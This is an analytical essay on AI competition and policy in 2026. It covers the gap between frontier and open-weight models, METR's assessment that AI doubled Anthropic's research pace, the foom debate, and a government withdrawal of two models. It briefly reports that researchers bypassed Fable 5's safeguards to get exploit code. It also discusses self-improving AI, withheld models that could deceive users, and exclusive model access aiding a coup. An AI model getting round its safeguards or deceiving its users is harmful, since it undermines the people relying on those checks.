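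Other developers could make up some of the shortfall too, but the best American alternative, Amazon's Ergo, is well behind. Amazon published its weights on 1 December, and two days later Raschka put it 177 days behind the frontier, about twice as far as K3.1 Pro. A rule meant to slow Chinese labs could therefore also leave customers elsewhere with a weaker alternative to American labs. Those customers would keep every model they had already downloaded, but the US government and a handful of developers have a large influence on how good the next one is.

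### When a spending gap closes and when it does not

Measurements of the gap so far cannot establish whether it will last. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) approach this question mathematically in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026). They compare a leader that spends more on training every year with a follower on a fixed budget. The follower still improves, because both benefit from better chips and algorithms.

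They begin with loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text that it has not seen. Loss falls as a power of effective compute, which counts gains from better hardware, algorithms and data as well as extra spending. After *t* years the gap in loss between the two is

ΔL = A[(gₐgₕ)^t C₀]^(−α) − A[(gᵢgₐgₕ)^t C₀]^(−α)

The first term is the follower's loss and the second is the leader's. C₀ is the effective compute that both start with, and A and α are constants. The three growth factors are yearly: gₕ for hardware (about 1.36), gₐ for algorithms and data (about 2.8), and gᵢ for the leader's rising investment (about 3). The follower's effective compute therefore grows 3.8-fold a year and the leader's 11.4-fold.

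The gap between the two terms grows at first, then shrinks towards zero as both terms do. The paper estimates that halving a model's errors takes about 90 times as much compute, which makes α about 0.15. With these numbers, the gap peaks after three and a half years, at 22% of the loss both started with. It is still 10% after ten years and falls below 2% only after twenty.

An earlier paper by the same group, *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025), made this argument for loss and some test scores. The new paper examines which measures of performance behave the same way. Let P(C) be a model's performance with effective compute C, and assume P is smooth and never falls as C rises.

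- P is *meek* if P(b^t C₀) − P(a^t C₀) tends to zero as t grows, for every pair of growth rates b > a > 1 and every starting point C₀. A developer whose compute grows more slowly still catches up in the end.
- P is *mighty* if it is not meek. Some gap then lasts forever, though it need not grow.

Every metric with an upper limit is meek. A score out of 100 cannot pass 100, so both developers climb towards the same ceiling and the distance between them disappears. (The ceiling may be lower than 100, if no amount of compute would get every answer right.)

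Metrics without an upper limit can go either way, and the boundary is the function log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. A metric is meek if it grows more slowly than this, meaning that P(C)/log log C tends to zero, and mighty otherwise. (The theorem also requires the metric's rate of growth relative to log log C to settle into only rising or only falling.)

The boundary is at log log C because the gap between the two developers on that scale approaches a constant. The logarithm of compute is t log b + log C₀ for the leader and t log a + log C₀ for the follower. The difference between these keeps growing, but their ratio approaches log b / log a. A second logarithm turns the ratio into a difference, which approaches log(log b / log a), or about 0.6 with the growth rates above.

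Very few useful measures grow as slowly as log log C. Squaring the amount of compute, say from 10²⁵ operations to 10⁵⁰, adds only 0.69 to it. In practice most measures without a ceiling are mighty:

| How performance grows with compute | Example | Gap in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Up to a ceiling | Score on a fixed test | Closes |
| In line with log log C | The boundary case | Stays constant |
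| In line with log C | Number of nines of reliability (99%, 99.9% and so on) | Grows steadily |
| As a power of C | Length of task a model can complete | Grows faster and faster |

Chess shows how one skill can belong in two of these rows. Any cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so cheap chess programs have caught up with the best ones at beating humans. When programs play each other, more compute can still make a program stronger.

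### A worked example with two developers

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose two developers both have models that make an error on 1% of steps, and that a single error ruins a task. The leader's error rate halves every year, and the follower's falls by 30%. If errors are independent, a task of n steps succeeds with probability (1 − ε)^n, where ε is the error rate. Setting that probability to one half gives the length of task that a model completes half the time:

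n = log(0.5) / log(1 − ε) ≈ 0.69 / ε

| | Start | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's error per step | 1% | 0.031% | 0.001% |
| Follower's error per step | 1% | 0.17% | 0.028% |
| Leader's success on a 100-step task | 37% | 97% | 99.9% |
| Follower's success on a 100-step task | 37% | 85% | 97% |
| Leader's task length at 50% success | 69 steps | 2,200 steps | 71,000 steps |
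| Follower's task length at 50% success | 69 steps | 410 steps | 2,450 steps |

On the 100-step task, the gap between the leader and the follower peaks at 17 percentage points after three years, then narrows to 12 after five years and 3 after ten. But the leader can handle tasks 5 times as long as the follower can after five years, and 29 times as long after ten. The same trend therefore supports the utility view for customers with a fixed job to do, and the platform view for customers who always want to hand over a bigger one.

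Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the point with two software engineers. One has to check the AI's code every few hours anyway and wants fewer mistakes between checks. The other wants to hand over the longest task the AI can complete. Over time, the first engineer will care less which model they use, while the second will keep paying for the best.

The example also shows that measuring a lag in months can mislead. After ten years, the follower has the success rate that the leader had after five, so it is about five years behind, its longest lag so far. But on the customer's 100-step task, the follower's success rate is only three percentage points below the leader's.

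Chip controls can only delay a rival if a capability has a ceiling, but they can preserve a lasting lead if it has none. The rule on remote access could therefore keep Chinese labs behind on the longest and hardest projects without stopping them from eventually reaching some fixed level of skill.

### How well the model fits, and its limits

Today's open-weight developers are doing better than the follower in the MIT model. At the paper's growth rates, a follower with a fixed budget advances at 55% of the leader's speed, so its lag should grow by more than five months a year. The measured lag has instead stayed at around three to six months since 2023. One reason is that developers like DeepSeek do not have fixed budgets. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro, from April 2026, took almost three times as much training compute as V3, from December 2024. Distillation may be another reason. A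 university or small company that trained its own models on a constant budget would resemble the follower more closely, and would probably have fallen much further behind.

The leader's spending may not keep tripling either. Fogelson and colleagues note that it depends on revenue, so the gap in compute could itself shrink if better models stopped earning enough to pay for the next ones. They also prove that if compute grew as a power of time, which is slower than exponential growth, every metric would keep the same classification, but convergence would take longer.

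The framework does not cover winner-take-all contests. If a government gives a contract to whichever model scores highest, the leader wins it every time, even when the second-best model is almost identical. If luck also affects the result, so that the better model wins only most of the time, a follower wins more often as it closes the gap in ability.

The model also assumes that everyone shares the same algorithmic progress, which would not be true if a lab's AI made discoveries that the lab kept secret. If followers' algorithms improved 1.7-fold a year instead of 2.8-fold, or about half as many doublings, they would move at 34% of the leader's speed instead of 55%. On a metric with a ceiling, they would still catch up eventually as long as some progress reached them, but much later.

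The paper also does not address what happens when the leader uses its extra compute to run more copies of a model. Two companies might have equally good models, but the one with 100 times as many chips could do 100 times as much work, and open weights do not narrow a difference in chips. Fogelson and colleagues leave for future research how running more copies affects economic returns.

Long delays are the most serious limitation during a rapid capability rise, because the theorems describe what happens as time goes to infinity. In the worked example, the gap was widest after three years, and a customer who gave up on the follower then would have had no evidence in the data that the gap was about to narrow.

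## Anthropic's faster research in 2026 and the dispute over a single leader

The MIT model assumes that all developers share the same progress in algorithms, which becomes less plausible if a lab's own AI does much of the research. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this long before such AI existed, on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008, and debated it again live in 2011 (Dai and Crowley, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*). Both thought AI could make the world change much faster. Yudkowsky expected one project to improve itself and outpace everyone else, while Hanson expected the gains to spread through an economy that trades innovations.

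### The argument of 2008

In the book of the debate by Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues, Hanson begins by asking the reader to think like a venture capitalist who has received a business plan from an imaginary company called UberTool. The company makes tools that help make better tools. It plans to keep its main improvements to itself and use them to speed up its own developers, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asks what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

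Hanson thought history gave little reason for confidence. Douglas Engelbart, whose group built the first computer mouse and an early hypertext system in the 1960s, had similarly planned to build computer tools that would make his team better at building computer tools. The tools spread widely, but mostly through other companies. Hanson argued that progress usually comes from many small improvements made in different places, and that every firm produces only a small fraction of what it uses, so a company that cut itself off would lose more than it gained. For the same reason, he expected AI systems that could easily exchange parts and knowledge to beat systems that could not.

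Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools had improved only a small part of the work, because the thinking still happened in human brains, which the tools could not upgrade. An AI that redesigned itself would improve the system doing the research. This is the strongest form of research feedback, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI.

Yudkowsky compared AI self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, built under a Chicago sports ground in 1942. If each neutron leads to slightly less than one new neutron on average, the reaction dies out. At an average of 1.0006, the Chicago reaction doubled about every two minutes. Yudkowsky thought self-improvement would likewise either fizzle or explode, because steady growth would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

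That explains a sudden rise in capability but not why a single project would win. On the second point, Yudkowsky argued that a project slightly ahead when the feedback took hold could be far ahead by the time the runner-up reached the same point. He also doubted that AIs with different designs could trade improvements, just as species cannot swap parts of their brains. When human ancestors evolved better brains, chimpanzees did not benefit.

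Neither man foresaw the industry of 2026. Hanson expected the leap to come from emulations, computer copies of scanned human brains. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that machine learning has progressed much faster than brain scanning, which makes Hanson's position less relevant than it was. The researcher Paul Christiano took over the case for gradual change in 2018, though he still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. Yudkowsky imagined a small team with a brilliant design, but OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each use more than a million H100-equivalents.

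### An ecosystem of firms

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues revived a version of Hanson's view in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They argue that general ability may first appear in a group of AI agents with different skills, with no single model able to do everything. For example, one agent might plan a financial report and pass the searching, document reading and calculations to others. One reason to expect this is that the most capable model is expensive to use for routine jobs, which gives businesses an incentive to buy cheap specialists and pay for the best model only when they need it.

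But an ecosystem of firms can still depend on one supplier. A thousand companies could sell specialised agents that all run on the same lab's model. If that model started to improve twice as fast, all of them would benefit for as long as the lab sold them the latest version. The argument also concerns how general ability first appears, and one member of the ecosystem could still pull ahead afterwards.

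### What METR measured at Anthropic

Like UberTool, Anthropic in 2026 uses its AI to build better AI. The best outside evidence on how much this helps is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR sent the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to work at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

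METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The part of the reasoning that it could publish works roughly like this:

1. Score each model on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.
2. Include models that Anthropic never released, and date them by when most of its employees could use them.
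3. Compare how fast scores rose before and after October 2025.

Anthropic's later rate of progress was 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In one year, the company made about as much progress as it would have made in two years at the old pace.

That interval is too narrow, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions, such as a different spread of task difficulty, and that most of these fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' capabilities, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. METR's overall judgement also drew on evidence it could not publish,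 and METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. He adds that, with public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic's progress had jumped once, with its Mythos models, and otherwise continued as before. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that a jump combined with a smaller rise in pace, to 1.63 times the old pace, also fits well. A jump gives a lead of a fixed size, which only a faster pace would keep widening.

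Anthropic's public example is less convincing than METR's data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the length of task its models can complete used to double every seven months and now doubles every four. It lists three models, released a year apart, which managed software tasks of about four minutes, an hour and a half, and 12 hours. Task length grew 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second, so these three models do not show an acceleration.

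### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but stressed that this was a guess. It was more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Other factors probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration to credit to AI, and one told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

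AI still mostly helped human researchers do their own work. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though staff described early signs of this. This is closer to Engelbart's idea of using computers to augment human intellect than to an AI that redesigns itself.

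Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster the researchers themselves must be working. She is at METR but did not work on the assessment. Her argument splits effective compute into two factors:

effective compute = training compute × gains from better algorithms

AI is speeding up only algorithmic progress. If that progress normally provides half of the growth, it must become three times as fast for the total to grow twice as fast. If it provides two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

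Better algorithms in turn require both labour and chips for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same chips, making discoveries two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. As researchers use up the easier ideas, they need even more labour to keep up the pace, so Cotra roughly estimates that the speedup would take ten times as much labour today.

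Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in informal polls, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Kwa (2026) started instead from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. If the code is as good as before, every model he tried implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. He notes that some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

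The feedback could strengthen. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. By her own formula, though, each doubling of the rate of discovery takes four times as much labour if experiment compute does not grow.

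In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist doubts that research feedback is the main cause of Anthropic's speedup. On Epoch's public index, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited AI agents with that because they were not good enough yet. Anthropic's progress did not speed up in 2024 but did so by a similar amount in late 2025. The frontier as a whole has not sped up twice. Anthropic's later speedup may have come from starting large-scale training of reasoning models about a year after OpenAI did.

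This objection fits METR's finding that factors other than AI were important in late 2025. It does less to explain why METR thought AI was responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for this view.

### What Anthropic redacted and when the public found out

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR could say where a redaction affected its conclusions, and it wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. Halfway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between improving capabilities and safety.

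METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models. But it acknowledged that companies could deny it access in future if it criticised redactions. It also disclosed that a team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the team member's work.

In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. A private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible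 that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. It applies when Anthropic observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra argued on 6 November that METR's findings showed it already had. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

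Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the whole industry to slow down on 12 September (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). A company can want the industry to slow down and still not want to slow down alone. But the public learned how fast Anthropic was moving only after METR had spent eleven weeks inside the company. At the new pace, Anthropic makes about as much progress in eleven weeks as it used to make in five months.

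### A follower four months behind

Suppose that one lab leads and another is four months behind, as the best open-weight models were in early 2026. Call the old pace of both labs 1. The leader then speeds up to pace L and the follower to pace F. After t months, the distance between them, counted in months of progress at the old pace, is

gap = 4 + (L − F) × t

To get the time that the follower needs to reach the leader's current level, divide the gap by F. To get the lag as analysts usually measure it, which is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, divide by L instead. This is the position after one year:

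| Leader's pace | Follower's pace | Gap, in months at the old pace | Measured lag | Time to reach the leader's current level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 months | 4 months |
| 2 | 1 | 16 | 8 months | 16 months |
| 2 | 1.5 | 10 | 5 months | 6.7 months |
| 2 | 1.75 | 7 | 3.5 months | 4 months |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 months | 2 months |

If a follower starts four months behind and only the leader's pace doubles, after a year the follower will need 16 months to get to where the leader already is. If both paces double, it will need two months. To keep that time at four months, the follower has to get three-quarters of the leader's speed-up.

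The distribution of power between labs depends less on the size of the speed-up than on whether other labs share it. If the leader moves 1.3 times as fast, the low end of METR's range, and the follower does not speed up, the follower needs 7.6 months, almost four times as long as when both labs double their pace.

The measured lag can also be falsely reassuring. In the second row it is eight months, but the follower needs sixteen months to catch up.

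A follower might instead copy everything the leader does, four months later. If the leader's pace doubled, the lag would still be four months, but it would represent eight months of progress at the old pace. Shared research therefore fully protects a follower only if the sharing gets faster too.

The example allows a rough test. If Anthropic had led since October 2025 and nobody else had sped up, a developer that started four months behind would have had a measured lag of nine months by December 2026. The best open-weight model was only about three months behind the best public model. Either the followers have sped up too, or much of Anthropic's faster progress went into catching up with OpenAI. Neither explanation fits a single leader pulling away, at least among models the public can use.

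### What spreads a speed-up

Faster research spreads most directly through products. If AI helps researchers mainly by writing and running their experiments, a competitor that can buy a good coding agent gets much of the same help. Hanson's UberTool kept its best tools to itself, whereas Anthropic sells many of its tools and needs the revenue. But the competitor has to wait until the model goes on sale, and Anthropic's policy on degraded answers, though reversed, shows that the company can consider treating competitors differently from other customers.

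Sales also help the seller stay ahead, because they pay for more compute. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year when he wrote in 2026. Competition from open-weight models weakens this effect by holding down prices.

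Staff who change jobs spread ideas between labs, but their old employer loses their labour. If hiring was an important cause of Anthropic's acceleration, as one of its researchers thought, some of that acceleration may have come from labour its competitors lost. A lab that is growing fast and about to list on the stock market can attract more people than it loses, in which case staff moves concentrate expertise in that lab.

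Publication can spread a method to everyone at once. OpenAI did not publish how it trained its first reasoning models in 2024, but DeepSeek described a working method in January 2025. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic's speed-up is also an example of a method spreading, because OpenAI got the same benefit first and then lost its lead. This supports Hanson's view, although a delay of about a year is long if the leader can make two years of progress in that time.

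Competitors can also copy a model by distillation. This gives them the model's abilities, including programming, but does not reveal how its developer trained it or which experiments failed. A distilled model can still speed up their own research.

### What keeps a speed-up private

Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, also argued that the details could show other labs how to go faster. This suggests that Anthropic thinks it has useful knowledge its competitors lack. These statements are weak evidence, because a company about to sell shares has reasons to sound ahead and to protect anything that might be valuable.

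Secrecy about methods matters more as AI takes over more of the research. Ideas spread between companies when employees change jobs. If AI agents made most of the discoveries and only a few employees understood them, less knowledge would spread this way.

Labs can also keep whole models to themselves. On 24 November Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on talks with more than two dozen sources about the growing gap between AI's power and people's control over it. Allen (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, adds that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. Some insiders think researchers can solve the problem, while others say the companies should stop training new models. These are employees' views, and neither company has announced that it will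 never release a particular model.

Holding back a dangerous model protects the public, but it also blocks the main way a speed-up spreads. If staff keep using the model for research, only the lab benefits, and a small group has the kind of exclusive access that could help it carry out a coup. If the lab stops using the model too, there is no private speed-up. A model that could deceive its users would also be dangerous inside the lab, so some of the reasons for withholding it from customers are reasons to restrict its use by staff.

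Even if every method and model were public, labs with less compute for experiments would not get the same speed-up. In Cotra's formula, a lab with the same researchers and AI as the leader but a quarter of its chips for experiments makes discoveries half as fast, and a lab with a ninth of the chips makes them a third as fast. AI agents also need chips to run on. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, whose rough impression is that AI companies use their models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users do.

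Yudkowsky's picture of a small project has held up worst on chips. Hanson's optimism about sharing also looks weakest there, because labs cannot share chips as freely as ideas. As AI gets better at research, the remaining difference between labs depends more on chips.

### What METR's evidence cannot show about rivals

METR studied only one company, so its assessment cannot show whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind also doubled their pace, or which row of the table describes the frontier labs. METR got a figure of 1.4 when it included other developers' models, but this does not settle the question because METR had no comparable access to those developers' internal models. A competitor's public scores could look flat while its staff were using a much better model internally.

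The evidence about Anthropic's unreleased models is also indirect. METR saw the models' test scores but did not ask to use the models. Scores on Anthropic's benchmarks are close to the maximum, and METR is unsure how far gains on tasks with clear answers carry over to open-ended work. A lab could double its pace on tasks with clear answers and improve much less at choosing which research to do next.

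METR has also worked inside OpenAI, in a three-week exercise with the research group Redwood Research. The exercise tested how well OpenAI monitors its internal AI agents, not how much the agents speed up its research. To compare the labs, an evaluator would need the same data from each for the same months, including the scores of unreleased models, the dates when staff began to use them, and the number of chips given to experiments.

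## The June 2026 withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Governments can withhold a model, as labs can. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US government barred foreigners from using them. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 returned nineteen days later.

### How Mythos led to an executive order

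Anthropic announced the first Mythos model in April 2026. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic gave it only to partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. Around the start of June, the company extended access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries, according to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026).

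Mythos also pushed the White House towards a policy on frontier models. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that some officials had compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the US medicines regulator. A draft from May would have let developers show the government a model up to 90 days before release. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports that President Trump then postponed the signing ceremony because he worried that such a policy could weaken America's technological lead. The order he signed on 2 June cut the period to 30 days.

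The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a scheme that works like this:

1. The National Security Agency runs classified tests of models' cyber abilities, and its director decides which ones are "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
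3. The developer and the government choose together which partners get early access.

The 30 days cover only the period before release to trusted partners, so the public could wait longer. Developers could decline to take part, and the order barred the use of this section to create a mandatory licence. King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* reports that the White House denied in a social media post that it was overseeing AI models at all, citing "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

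### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only Glasswing partners could use it. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for potentially harmful help with cyber security.

At 5:21pm on a Friday in June 2026, Anthropic received a US government directive to suspend every foreign national's access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specifics about the security concern. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban applied to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, and that the company disabled both models late that night.

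Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the directive to a report by researchers at Amazon, which both invests in Anthropic and competes with it. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic had not mentioned this in its statement on the day of the ban.

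Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If those tests are right, the ban did not stop anyone from doing what the Amazon researchers had done.

### Why a ban on foreigners removed the models for everyone

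The government did not publish its directive. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* concludes that the directive most likely rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law on exporting goods with both civilian and military uses. Under this law, the Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for any activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent letters of this kind, naming particular buyers, to companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China, but it had never used one so broadly.

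The ban covered foreigners inside the United States because export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export (a "deemed export"), even if the technology never leaves the country.

Export controls gave the government a statutory power to restrict access that the order of 2 June did not. According to Just Security's analysis of that order, the courts would quickly block a mandatory licensing scheme that had no basis in statute. The export law reached only foreign users, but a company that cannot check nationality in real time has to withdraw its product from everyone to comply with a ban on foreign users.

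Anthropic could comply within hours because Fable 5 runs only on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners operate, and customers never hold a copy of it. A customer who has downloaded an open-weight model is much harder to cut off, particularly if they also own the chips it runs on.

| How a foreign customer runs the model | Who abroad can cut the customer off | What the customer still has |
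|---|---|---|
| Closed model on the developer's or a cloud company's servers | The developer, the cloud company, or a government that can give either of them orders | Nothing of that model |
| Downloaded open-weight model on rented chips | The owner of the chips, or a government that can give the owner orders | The weights, which another host could run |
| Downloaded open-weight model on the customer's own chips | Nobody | A working model, but no right to later versions |

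The US government could not have recalled Moonshot's Kimi models in the same way, because Moonshot publishes their weights. The government's directive could remove a capability only from companies that obeyed it.

The next ban on foreigners' access might not affect Americans. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI companies to consider whether they need controls that establish a user's nationality. Such controls would have let Anthropic keep Fable 5 available to American customers in June. They would also make a ban on foreigners easier to impose and maintain, since few American voters or businesses would notice it.

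### The restoration, and OpenAI's limited release

Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the report with the government and Amazon. It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Four days later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, withdrew the controls after a new evaluation of what he called "diversion risks", as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports. In export law, diversion means goods reaching someone who should not have them. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

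In return, Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, staff to help test them, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards), and computing capacity for government research. The company had already worked with the government on testing for nearly two years, but it made these new voluntary commitments while its best models were off the market.

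OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it released the model only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes the partners as vetted by the federal government, and quotes OpenAI's objection that such a process should not become "the long-term default". On 8 July the administration approved a broad launch. Lee's *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026) takes the delay as evidence that the government was not simply singling out Anthropic.

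The cut-off was short, as the utility view predicts, and for roughly the predicted reasons. Anthropic pushed to get its product back on sale, and its customers could use Claude Opus 4.8 or a competitor's model in the meantime. But neither Anthropic nor its customers had wanted the cut-off. Competition between suppliers offers little protection from a government with legal authority over all the leading ones. For twelve days, GPT-5.6 was very close to the "permissioned frontier" that Konwinski had warned about.

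### The security case and the case for published rules

The government said little in public about its reasons, but there is a serious case for acting quickly. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 has the same abilities, with safeguards that restrict their use. If someone had fully bypassed those safeguards, anyone with a subscription could have used these abilities to attack computer systems. Officials who waited for Congress or a court might have acted too late, and publishing the evidence could have shown attackers how to bypass the safeguards.

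Even critics accept part of this. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same.

But export controls were poorly suited to the danger. As written, the directive left an American criminal free to use the jailbreak, and it took Mythos away from allied governments that had gained access less than two weeks earlier for their defence. Anthropic also reports that the Commerce Department's testing centre found Fable 5's safeguards extraordinarily strong before and after the new classifier.

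Critics object most to the lack of rules. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* includes the complaint that the government had created an "arbitrary, post-hoc system". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order of 2 June set up an involuntary approval regime from the start, whatever its wording. The White House opposes regulating AI but, as Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* observes, shapes the industry through case-by-case interventions. A developer therefore cannot tell what standard its next model has to meet, and has a strong reason to stay on good terms with the president.

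The Center for American Progress gives two hypothetical examples of what a president could do with this kind of discretion. He could secretly approve the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, as a trusted partner before an election. He could also delay one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family had invested. The think tank has no evidence that either has happened.

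Some people suspected that the ban was a reprisal. In February the Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, during a dispute over how the military could use Claude. GPT-5.6 was also delayed, which makes reprisal less likely to be the whole explanation. But OpenAI received a request and could still launch to selected partners, while Anthropic received an order and lost every customer for its two best models. Without a published standard, outsiders cannot tell whether this difference in treatment was due to the models or to the companies' relations with the White House.

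Anthropic and the Center for American Progress would both let the government stop a release, so the disagreement is narrower than it appears. Anthropic wants a transparent process, set in law and based on technical facts. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. With these changes, the government would still make the final decision about release, but the people affected could find out why it had acted and challenge the decision.

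### The August framework and the September accord

The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. The tests behind it are classified. Participating developers may therefore know how the government decides which models to examine and who gets early access, but their customers do not.

On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president presented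 the accord as a way to work with AI companies instead of regulating them.

The public could learn more about the labs from audits, although METR's experience at Anthropic suggests that much depends on what a company lets its auditor publish. But audits, internal controls and board oversight apply to the companies, so they do not address the problem that the June withdrawal exposed, which is that customers still cannot look up the conditions under which the government would order a model off the market.

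### What countries without a frontier lab can lose

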